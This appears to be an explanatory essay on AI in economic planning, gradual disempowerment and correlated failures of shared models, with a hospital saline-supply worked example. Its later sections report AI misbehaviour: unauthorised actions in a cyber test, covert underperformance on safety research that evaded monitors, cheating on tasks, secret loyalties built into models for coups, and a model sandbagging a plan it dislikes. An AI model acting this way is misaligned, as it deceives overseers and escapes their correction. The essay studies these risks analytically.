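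Researchers need to compare how simulated workers and real people respond to taxes. Survey answers alone are not a sufficient test, because Park and colleagues' simulations matched them well but did poorly on choices that cost people money. A government could have the model forecast the effects of a new tax credit, then test the credit in a few randomly chosen towns. But a short trial would still miss slow responses, such as people choosing different careers.

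### Dividing a health budget

Even with perfect forecasts, part of a policy remains a political choice. Suppose a health ministry has $10 million for three programmes:

| Programme | Cost to fund fully | Healthy years of life gained |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure checks in cities | $6 million | 3,000 |
| Rural clinics | $5 million | 1,250 |
| A drug for a rare disease | $4 million | 200 |

The ministry can fund part of a programme and get the same share of its benefit. A model can immediately work out the best budget for each of several rules:

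| Rule | City checks | Rural clinics | Drug | Healthy years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain the most healthy years | $6m | $4m | $0 | 4,000 |
| Fund rural clinics fully | $5m | $5m | $0 | 3,750 |
| Treat everyone with the rare disease | $6m | $0 | $4m | 3,200 |

The model can also calculate how much health patients gain and lose under each rule. Treating everyone with the rare disease gives them 200 healthy years, but other patients lose 1,000. The ministry should therefore fund the drug only if it values a year for patients with the disease more than five times as highly as a year for people who use rural clinics. The model can calculate that ratio, but it can't determine from the health data whether these patients' claim is strong enough to justify it.

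In 1990, Oregon officials ranked medical treatments by cost and benefit. The draft list put some dental work above surgery for appendicitis, and officials abandoned the method after public protests. The problem was partly crude data, which a good AI model could help correct. But many people also thought that saving a life should come before treating minor complaints, however cheaply those could be treated. Better data wouldn't resolve that disagreement, because people were objecting to the goal of the list.

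### Farrell and Shalizi on bureaucracy

In their May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi argue that choosing between conflicting goals is a large part of what bureaucracies do. Officials face demands that can't be measured on a common scale, so they have to settle for arrangements that are good enough. Farrell and Shalizi criticise writers who treat bureaucracy mainly as a way to pass orders down, with disobedience at the lower levels as the chief problem. Obedient AI agents would solve that problem, but they wouldn't settle the conflicts between goals.

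They also expect AI to create new conflicts, because any summary of society leaves something out and the omission usually helps somebody. Grain traders in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. A farmer whose wheat fell just short of a grade got the lower price. The owner of the grain elevator could then mix it with better wheat until the mixture just qualified for the higher grade, and keep the difference. Farmers knew they were losing money but struggled to explain how. People who lose out under an AI system may find their losses even harder to explain, because the model's categories may not correspond to anything they can name.

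Leaders can be misled too. During Mao's famine, provincial officials exaggerated their harvests, and the central authorities took grain that people needed to survive. Farrell and Shalizi warn that models trained to avoid politically awkward subjects could hide similar problems from the officials who rely on them. Officials could also phrase their questions to get the answers they want.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI could replace a whole bureaucracy, but weaker reasons to expect that bureaucracies will keep most of their staff. A ministry could still have people in it with only 50 officials and 5,000 AI agents. Officials don't have an objective way to compare the value of a clinic with that of a harbour either, and a minister could hand that judgement to a model as easily as to a committee.

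In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell discusses who would benefit from such a change. He contrasts reformers who want officials to carry out their leader's programme faithfully with those who want officials to have more freedom to respond to the public. Some of the same technology could serve either aim. An agent that checks every permit against the minister's instructions makes local officials more obedient, while one that does their paperwork gives them time to visit the site. Farrell suspects the difference between the two aims resembles that between Soviet plans to direct everything by computer and the work of Stafford Beer, who designed Chile's Cybersyn.

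### Planning one part of the economy

Planning a single service avoids many of these difficulties. The operator of an electricity grid has a fairly narrow goal: to meet demand safely at the lowest cost. It can do this without deciding how much a clinic is worth. It also learns of its mistakes quickly, because the grid's frequency drops within seconds if power stations supply too little electricity. If AI forecasts the wind more accurately, the operator can keep fewer stations on standby.

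In 2020, Togo used a machine-learning model to help decide which poor people would receive emergency cash, because it had no full register of who they were. *Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the model used satellite images and phone records to estimate who was poorest. This method wrongly left out 4% to 21% fewer poor people than the government's alternative of choosing whole areas, but 9% to 35% more than a complete register would have. People without phones could not qualify.

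Togo's model was useful because the alternative was worse and the payments were urgent. It was a small model built for one job, so its mistakes did not spread to banks or shipping lines. A foundation model might do the job better, but if the same model also advised local lenders, a family it misjudged could lose both the emergency payment and a loan.

Procurement is partly a technical problem, like running the grid, and partly a choice about priorities, like setting the health budget. A model can check whether a school is paying too much for paper by comparing the price with what other buyers pay, but those prices don't show whether the school needs paper more than it needs a nurse.

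All these partial plans, like Walmart's, depend on prices from outside markets. Each additional service the government planned would leave fewer of those prices, so ten successful partial plans would be weak evidence that a hundred could work together.

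## How delegation could spread and become hard to reverse

Most organisations that use AI today could go back to working without it. Banks still employ loan officers, and Andon Labs could hand its Stockholm café to a human manager tomorrow. Some researchers think organisations will gradually lose this ability, even if no model tries to seize power.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that as AI replaces human work and thinking in the economy, culture and government, people will lose influence over all three. For example, a state that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has to give their interests some consideration, but one that gets its revenue from automated companies has less reason to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people also lose every realistic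 way of restoring their influence, so heavy reliance on AI is not enough by itself.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes an extreme hypothetical version called the "production web". Companies buy software that manages staff better than managers do, and those that don't buy it fall behind. The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another. Regulators can't follow the deals, and because goods are cheap and plentiful, nobody can prove in court that the companies are harming consumers. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend on these companies for their basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and other resources that people need to survive.

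Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, then with banks that automate themselves, and the outcome is the same each time. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, where different people lead at different times and the rest carry on if one wanders off. Correcting one company or model may therefore achieve little while all of them remain under the same competitive pressure.

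Applied to a few models that allocate resources, the argument needs four claims to be true:

- Competition rewards delegation.
- Organisations lose the skills and suppliers they would need to go back.
- The bodies that should correct the models come to rely on them.
- Control passes to the models or their owners.

If each of the four claims had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be about 24%, so someone can find every claim plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

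### Why competition favours delegation

Suppose a loan officer's review costs a bank $200 per loan and prevents an average loss of $150. The bank saves $50 a loan by dropping the review. But the officer's independent judgement also helps people outside the bank, for instance by giving a second opinion to a canner whom other banks have refused. If that help is worth $100 a loan, the review is worth $250 in total. Competition still pushes the bank to drop it, because the bank doesn't collect the extra $100.

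In decades of research cited by *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), people sometimes relied on automation too much and sometimes rejected it after seeing it make a mistake. Competition also punishes companies that delegate badly, as Andon Labs found when its café's agent ordered 3,000 gloves. But it mainly punishes a firm for doing worse than its rivals, so if the same bad forecast costs every bank 2% of its loans, none of them loses customers to a bank that judged better.

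Users may also prefer assistants that make more decisions for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might leave users with false beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, that of distorting a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. However, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, so a developer that trains its models on such ratings could unintentionally increase these risks. The conversations came from consumers, and the risk was highest in personal matters such as relationships, so the findings are weak evidence about how a bank or a ministry would use a model.

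### Losing the means to go back

A bank with 100 officers who can judge a loan without AI might stop training new ones. If a tenth of those who remain leave each year, it will have about 35 after ten years. Rebuilding will then cost more and take longer, because fewer experienced officers will be left to train new ones. Outside suppliers disappear too. A firm whose staff visit factories and write credit reports will probably close long before the last bank stops wanting its reports.

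*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a similar decline in government. In the simulation, officials spend their time and money on visible crises and lose the staff who can judge long-term questions. They then hand more decisions to AI, which further weakens their own judgement. Governments reach a point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest AI decisions. These dates depend on the simulation's assumptions and shouldn't be read as forecasts, since Sahoo did not observe any real government losing its capacity.

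Organisations can also recover lost skills. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, then brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt GPS. Textbooks and people who knew the method still existed. Sharma and colleagues cite this as a skill people can lose without becoming less able to act on their values. A bank that kept a few officers in practice could probably recover as well. Recovery would be much harder if all the banks let their officers go in the same decade, because none could hire from a rival.

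### When the checks use the same models

Organisations would be more likely to change course if outsiders noticed that delegation was going badly. But regulators and newspapers may rely on the same models as the banks they scrutinise. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that a supervisor can then believe several checks have succeeded when they have all failed in the same way.

AI could also improve supervision. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson argues that people could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were losing control. He adds that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, while a coup might not.

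One of Kulveit's co-authors is less confident about such advisers, writing in a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* that people might fail to act together even if each had a completely loyal AI representative. For example, AI diplomats for local governments in an arms race might invent new kinds of threats instead of reaching a settlement. The co-author thinks the outcome depends on whether coordination problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

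Correcting a shared forecast should be easier than ending an arms race, because a bank that learns its model is too pessimistic about canners can profit by lending to them. Getting banks to pay people to look for such mistakes is harder, because each bank would prefer its rivals to employ the loan officers whose independent judgement benefits them all.

### Who ends up in control

Davidson mainly objects to the last step of the argument. Even if nobody earned a wage, people would still own companies and land, and AI could invest their money for them. Since only a small fraction of people own much, he expects power to concentrate among them, without everyone being disempowered. He finds it hard to see why the few dozen people who lead the main countries and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves.

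Davidson guesses that if researchers solve alignment (making AI do what people intend), total disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. A commenter on *Gradual disempowerment* also questions how shareholders would lose their purchasing power and why no politician could win an election by opposing the change.

Critch's production web scenario has a related gap. Competition explains why people stop making the decisions, but it doesn't explain why the automated companies stop serving their shareholders, since a company that served them could trade just as fast. To explain that, Critch also assumes that the AI is misaligned because training leaves the companies with objectives that nobody fully understands.

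These objections are convincing about people who own a lot, but much less reassuring for people who don't. Even if a bank's model and a shipping line's model each did exactly what their owners wanted, the canning town could still end up without credit or shipping.

### A false report of a fuel shortage

Much of the argument so far would apply to any widespread automation. But when finance, logistics, news and policy all rely on a few models, one mistake can affect them all at the same time. Each sector may also treat the others' decisions as independent evidence, even though the same few models shaped them.

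Suppose a false report claims that the refinery supplying a region has closed. A bank, a haulage firm, a news service and the energy ministry each ask a model about it, and any model has a 10% chance of accepting the report:

| | Four independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one organisation acts on the report | 34% | 10% |
| All four act on it | 0.01% | 10% |
| Average number that act on it | 0.4 | 0.4 |

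Real models from different companies would fall somewhere between the columns, because their errors are related. The shared model causes fewer incidents, so an inspector who only counted incidents would think it safer. But when it fails, none of the four organisations can correct the others.

Suppose the region uses 100 tanker loads of fuel a day, receives 100 and has 500 in storage. With independent models, perhaps only the haulage firm accepts the report. It doubles its usual daily order from 20 loads to 40, so stocks fall by 20 loads a day. The bank keeps lending to fuel distributors, and a reporter phones the refinery and learns that it is open. After three days the firm returns to its usual order, and the region still has 440 loads in storage.

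When the model is shared, the news service reports the closure as a fact. Other hauliers and ordinary drivers ask the same model and double their purchases too, so the region now buys 200 loads a day. The bank's model rates fuel distributors as risky, and with less credit they can pay for only 80 loads a day. Stocks fall by 120 loads a day and run out on the fifth day. The ministry starts rationing, and because the shortage is now real, the model's forecast looks correct.

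Suppose an analyst at the ministry doubts the report at first and puts the chance of a shortage at 5%. She thinks a news story, a jump in fuel orders and a cut in credit are each five times as likely with a shortage as without one. If she treats them as three independent signs, her estimate rises to 87%. But if all three came from one model's reading of one report, they count as one sign, and her estimate should be only 21%.

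People can cause a shortage like this without AI. In September 2021, British drivers emptied many petrol stations after hearing that a few had closed for lack of delivery drivers, although refineries had plenty of fuel. A shared model might end such a panic faster, because its developer could correct every copy at once. But somebody would first have to find out that the refinery was open, which would take only a phone call if the news service or the ministry still employed someone to make it.

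An honest mistake is the easiest of these dangers to reverse, because the bank, the haulier and the model's developer all want to correct it once they notice. It can still do lasting damage, as a market crash can. Correction is harder if the model's owner benefits from the error or the model itself works against the people trying to correct it.

### Misuse by owners and governments

Myerson explains how AI could concentrate power even without a coup. He divides workers into "networkers", who could work from home during the pandemic, and "caretakers", who had to look after things in person. Networkers receive information, apply their experience to it and send out guidance. AI could in principle learn to do this from records of expert work. The number of networker jobs grew enormously in the twentieth century, and Myerson thinks the educated middle class that held them may have helped democracy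 spread. If AI replaces networkers, he expects larger organisations, directed by fewer people, to dominate the world.

The canning town's loan officer, the shipping line's route planner, the editor and the ministry official are four different people. Anyone who wanted to punish the town for how it voted would need several of them to go along with it, unless one model did all four jobs.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to take over a country. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could build a secret loyalty into its models, and that loyalty might survive testing and pass to later versions. A few people could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to plan a takeover. In his later notes, Davidson says such coups worry him more than gradual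 disempowerment because they would concentrate power further.

A secret loyalty would be especially valuable in a model that influenced all four sectors. The person it secretly served could use it to lower a rival's credit rating, delay the rival's deliveries and suppress news of both, without giving any of the organisations an order. In the fuel example, a speculator who had bought fuel in advance would have to fool only one model to make a profit.

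This is still an argument about what could happen. Myerson calls current predictions about AI's disruptive effects "informed speculation". Governments, as well as AI developers, could gain concentrated control. For example, a government could require every bank to use an approved model, then change what the model was allowed to recommend.

### Models that break their instructions

More direct evidence that models sometimes act against their instructions comes from a test described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic uses for general-release models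 were off.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that one of the company's models did worse on some safety research without disclosing it, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. The security startup Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) reports that AI agents' rates of cheating on test tasks range from under 1% of runs for the best model to more than 60% for the worst.

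These results show that a planner could get worse work than it asked for without knowing, though none of them shows a model trying to take over an economy. Suppose a ministry asks a model for the cheapest way to supply twenty towns, and the model puts in less effort because it objects to the policy. The ministry would receive a complete plan and might never learn that a much better one existed. The same behaviour could save lives if a dictator had asked the model to find hidden grain. But an elected government needs the model to refuse openly, so that officials know the work isn't done and can debate the objection.

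Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed how much harm such behaviour could do. Writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, they agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July. But they thought this was mainly because of the models' limited abilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They worked only from Anthropic's report, and the company could have blocked publication of the review, although it removed nothing.

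METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, also found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Limited ability is a poor long-term protection because organisations will hand models more decisions as the models improve.

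### Rivals, switching and refusal

Close competition among the leading developers could interrupt this process. Their shares of business spending can change greatly within a year, and many businesses already pay more than one of them. A developer that openly abused its position could lose many customers within months.

But Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash in the AI industry could let the dominant firms absorb their competitors unless regulators act first. Switching suppliers also protects against some dangers much better than others. A bank can escape high prices, an outage or a model with a secret loyalty by moving to another supplier. Switching helps much less with an unintentional error if the new model makes the same one, and the bank can't escape an abuse it doesn't detect.

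People can also resist delegation. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes the problem worse. People who lose jobs or control over their lives organise, and their resistance can slow or redirect the change. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI and won limits on its use. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide shift towards delegation less likely.

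History only partly supports this argument. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines from 1811, did not keep the machines out for long. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. He also expects workers and firms whose income depends on AI to defend it. Resistance may therefore change how fast organisations delegate, and on what terms, more often than it stops them.

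People can refuse most effectively while others still depend on their work. The Hollywood writers had this power because studios couldn't easily replace them. Myerson's caretakers may keep it longer than networkers. If the ministry's model sends the region's last fuel to the wrong towns, tanker drivers can refuse to deliver it. A loan officer whose bank no longer needs her has no comparable way to stop a bad decision.

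## Keeping several independent decision-makers

An institution that wants to be able to overrule its AI model has to pay for that ability while the model is still working well. Suppose a group of 12 hospitals uses 2,000 bags of saline a day. An AI agent forecasts how much each hospital will need and places the orders. The purchasing manager is happy with the agent, but she doesn't want one bad forecast to leave all 12 hospitals short.

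Hospitals can run short of supplies even when AI is not involved. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded a North Carolina factory that made about 60% of America's intravenous fluids, and many hospitals postponed operations.

### Finding out which model decides what

The manager starts with a list of decisions, such as how much to order, which supplier to use and which hospital goes short first. For each one, she writes down which model makes it, what data the model reads, what happens if nobody intervenes, and how long the hospitals could manage without it. She also has to ask outsiders, because her wholesaler may use AI to divide scarce stock among its customers, and the health ministry may use AI to warn of shortages. If both systems run on the same foundation model as her own agent, the three systems may give her little more than one independent forecast.

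Making the list takes staff time, and suppliers may not answer. In the Bank of England's latest survey, 54% of financial firms reported difficulty applying their usual checks to vendors' models (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). But firms rated only about 7% of their AI systems as highly important, so the list of systems to investigate first can be short.

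A regulator can collect such lists from a whole industry. From 2027, British financial firms will have to report more detail about their outside suppliers, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. The reports would need to name the foundation model as well as the supplier, because two suppliers may sell the same model.

### Choosing a second model by its mistakes

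The manager next looks for a second model to check the first. She collects 1,000 past decisions about whether a hospital needed an extra delivery, all with known outcomes. Her agent got 40 of them wrong. She then tests two possible backups on the same cases:

| | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 50 | 80 |
| Mistakes shared with her agent | 30 | 8 |
| Disagreements with her agent | 30 | 104 |

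If her staff settle every disagreement correctly, only the shared mistakes remain, 8 with Model C and 30 with Model B, even though C is the worse forecaster. But at 15 minutes per disagreement, staff would spend 26 hours on C's cases and only 7.5 on B's. They will also sometimes choose the wrong side, and if they do so more than about 30% of the time, C is no longer the better choice.

### What extra models can't fix

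In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study mathematically whether a program with one set of data can produce several accurate predictors that rarely all fail on the same case. They find that the answer depends on why the predictors fail.

Several models may all fail because their training data leave something out. Suppose one hospital in 1,000 has a burns unit, which needs far more saline than an ordinary ward. If the training data cover 1,000 randomly chosen hospitals, the chance that none has a burns unit is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Every model trained on those data may then underestimate what a burns unit needs, so adding models won't help. Reducing the chance to 1% takes data on about 4,600 hospitals. Cohen and colleagues prove that in some problems, no way of training a moderate number of models can avoid this need for more data. This is a worst-case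 result, so other problems may be easier.

Predictors may also fail because of chance in the training itself, such as the random numbers a program starts from. In that case, training again on the same data can help. Let q be the chance that one model gets a particular case wrong, and let ρ be the chance that its answer changes when the program keeps the same random numbers but trains on different data. If q is below one half, the chance that k models all get the case wrong is at most

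(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

for all but a fraction √ρ of the possible sets of data. If q is 10% and ρ is 1%, three models will all fail at most 2.7% of the time, and this holds for at least 90% of datasets.

Another method is to give each model its own share of the data. If each share is large enough to keep q at 10%, all three models will fail together only 0.1% of the time. Cohen and colleagues consider this more practical in most cases, because making ρ small requires a great deal of data. The disadvantage is that each model learns from less data, so it will usually be less accurate by itself.

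Buying from several vendors helps less if they all build on one foundation model. Suppose half the available foundation models never cause mistakes about burns units, while the other half cause them 40% of the time. A vendor that picks one at random has a 20% chance of being wrong. If three vendors pick independently, they will all be wrong 0.8% of the time. If all three build on the same randomly chosen model, they will all be wrong 3.2% of the time, although each vendor is still wrong 20% of the time.

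These theorems cover yes-or-no predictions with a definite right answer. Researchers still have to measure how independent Claude and GPT are, but the theorems give the purchasing manager a good reason to ask vendors about their training data and foundation models, and to prefer a second model that uses different information.

### Limits, practice and a way out

Two well-chosen models can still fail together, so the manager also sets limits that neither model can change. The ordering program blocks purchases above 21,000 bags a week, 50% more than usual, and reorders automatically if stocks fall below ten days' use. A named pharmacist can lift the cap by phone. Limits outside the model prevented crashes in Wang and Saxena's simulated markets. In this case, the ten-day minimum requires the hospitals to store 20,000 bags, and the cap could delay a justified large order.

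The hospitals also need people who can order without AI. Every three months, the buyers at one hospital could do so for a week while the other 11 order as usual. Skills can fade quickly without practice. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without AI, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

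The buyers would probably use these skills in real outages too. Outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures recorded in the first annual report under the European Union's rules on financial technology (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

To change suppliers, the hospitals need their own copy of past orders, stock levels, delivery times and every case in which staff overruled the model. The manager could test the copy by asking a rival supplier to load it and, within two days, produce the orders it would have recommended for last month. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to move their data and is due to abolish switching charges in January 2027. But the copy won't include what the old supplier's model learned from the data, so a new model may do worse at first.

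The backup could be an open-weight model, which the hospitals could download and run themselves, so its developer couldn't later cut off their access. British MPs pointed to this danger in July, citing American restrictions on access to the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. The hospitals would have to pay for machines and staff to maintain them, and the model might be weaker than the best commercial ones.

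### Testing the arrangement with a false report

The manager can test all this on a copy of the ordering system. She feeds it a false report that the saline factory has flooded, and her agent tries to order 60,000 bags. The cap cuts the order to 21,000. The second model, which reads delivery records instead of news, finds that trucks are still arriving on time and recommends the usual 14,000. The system sends the disagreement to a buyer, who phones the factory and learns that it is open.

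If both models output an order for 60,000 bags, they probably share a source or a blind spot. If the full order goes through, the agent has bypassed the cap. If the buyer approves the order without phoning anyone, the human check isn't working. The manager should also run the test with a report of a real flood. A model that uses only delivery records won't detect the flood until trucks stop arriving, and a buyer who has seen several false alarms may ignore a true one.

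Between tests, she can keep tracking how many mistakes the models share and how often staff side with each model. If staff always side with the main agent, the hospitals are paying for a second opinion that nobody uses. She should decide beforehand what counts as failure, such as more than 15 shared mistakes in 1,000 decisions or a ward running out during a practice week, because people can explain away a bad result afterwards.

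### Rules for critical suppliers

A regulator could find out whether the whole country relies on one model, which the hospitals can't do themselves. Financial regulators are already worried about firms relying on similar models. *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, warned this autumn that such firms could all react in the same way.

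The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets financial authorities designate technology suppliers as critical, then investigate them and issue recommendations. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that the authorities designated 19 suppliers in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. At a Paris conference on 2 December, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable.

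Britain has a similar regime. The Treasury designated four cloud providers as critical third parties in July and five more firms, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, in November (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). A parliamentary committee had asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026), but none of the nine firms is a specialist AI developer.

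Designating those developers as critical third parties would mainly help with outages. British oversight covers only the resilience of suppliers' services to financial firms, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Like Brunnermeier's stress test, this oversight could miss a mistaken forecast that every bank shares, so regulators would also have to compare the models' errors.

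Competition law can help keep several developers in business. A competition authority can try to block a merger between two of them, and courts can ban exclusive deals. In September 2025, an American judge barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app. But the government had brought that case in October 2020, and AI changes a lot in five years. Competition law also generally doesn't apply when rival developers' models happen to make the same mistakes, because the developers have neither made an agreement nor abused a dominant position.

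### Agents that bargain for different people

A more radical alternative is to give every person or organisation its own AI agent and let the agents trade. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which two people want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. One person's agent gives way, and the other agent pays it in a currency for agents. The agent that gave way can later spend this money on something its user cares about more. This design keeps prices, which depend on what each user is willing to give up.

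In Coase's theory, firms exist because using a market is costly. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents could greatly reduce the costs of searching, bargaining and making contracts. The hospitals might then buy from dozens of small suppliers instead of one large wholesaler. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI may also make large organisations cheaper to run. Coase wrote in 1937 that an invention like the telephone could reduce both the cost of using markets and the cost of running firms, and that its effect on the size of firms would depend on which fell more. Shahidi and colleagues also expect new problems, such as congestion when agents can send requests at almost no cost, and leave the overall effect on welfare an open question.

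Tomašev and colleagues warn that people with more capable agents may get better deals, as they did in Anthropic's trial market, and that a crash among fast-trading agents could spread to the rest of the economy. A separate currency would give some protection if regulators controlled its exchange for ordinary money, much as Brunnermeier's separate trading venues might contain a crash. But an agent market with no connection to the human economy would be useless.

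A market of agents could still depend on one model. Suppose saline really is scarce, and each of the 12 hospitals has an agent with an equal budget of points to spend on it. One hospital has four burns patients, while another can postpone some knee operations. Their agents will bid differently even if both run on the same model, because their hospitals have different patients. The bids therefore carry local knowledge, as Hayek thought prices did.

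Now suppose the false flood report appears instead. If the shared model accepts it, all 12 agents will bid more, and the price will rise as if the factory had closed. The agents still have different goals, because their hospitals set them, but they all judge the factory's situation the same way. Different instructions may help a little, as they did in Begin and colleagues' experiment. *Beyond the Sum* (2025) points out that agents can share knowledge perfectly through software, which is useful when the knowledge is correct but could also spread a mistake to every hospital.

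The hospitals could measure the problem by moving half of the agents to a different model while keeping their patients and budgets the same. A large change in the price would mean that it had depended heavily on the first model's judgement. If the price stayed the same, a buyer should still phone the factory, because the two models might share the mistake.

### Ostrom's police departments

In 1961, the political scientist Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues used the word "polycentric" to describe American cities governed by many formally independent bodies. They added that whether such bodies act independently in practice is an empirical question. The same question applies when 12 hospitals each have their own AI agent but all 12 agents run on the same model.

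Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics, studied how well systems with several independent decision-makers work. In the 1970s, many reformers wanted to merge America's small police departments into large ones. She and her colleagues compared similar neighbourhoods and found that small and medium-sized departments usually did at least as well as large ones at patrols and answering calls. Large organisations were better at running services such as crime laboratories.

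Her findings suggest that the hospitals could share a warehouse or a data centre while making their own judgements about patients and risks. But the hospitals are only partly comparable to those police departments, which did not all take advice from one source. A hospital that takes the same advice as the others may control its own budget and still add no independent judgement about the next shortage.

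### The case against enforced variety

Using a variety of models can mean using worse ones. Suppose the best model has a 4% chance each year of letting a hospital run out of saline, and the alternatives have a 6% chance. If 12 hospitals all use the best model, and any failure affects all of them at once, they will average 0.48 hospital shortages a year. If they use 12 independent alternatives, the average rises to 0.72.

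However, the chance of four or more hospitals running out in the same year falls from 4% to about 0.4%. A hospital that runs out can borrow saline from its neighbours unless they have all run out too, so the extra small shortages may be worth accepting. Real models share some errors, which reduces the benefit.

The argument for variety is much weaker when the hospitals can't help one another. If a model misreads a patient's X-ray, that patient doesn't benefit from another hospital reading someone else's correctly. In such cases, the hospitals should usually choose whichever model or combination of models makes the fewest mistakes. Accuracy also mattered more than variety for the employers that Kim and colleagues simulated.

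A second model also requires another contract and more staff time, and settling a disagreement between the models may take longer than a patient can wait. A shared model is often quicker to repair, since one update can correct every copy.

If a regulator required variety, someone would have to decide which models counted as different. In City Journal's *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety*, Adam Thierer uses Hayek's warning about the "pretence of knowledge" to argue against experts who want to direct other people's choices about AI. This is a strong objection to having an official assign a model to each bank, since that official would be a kind of central planner, but a weaker one to a rule that lets banks choose their own models and only makes them measure their shared errors and practise switching between models.

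Even that rule could backfire. Researchers cited in CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* argue that Europe's AI rules increasingly depend on large technology companies' infrastructure and expertise, and that this could strengthen those companies' influence. British regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical suppliers, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). If they eventually charged AI developers a flat fee, Google could easily afford it, but a small developer with an unusually independent model might stop selling to banks.
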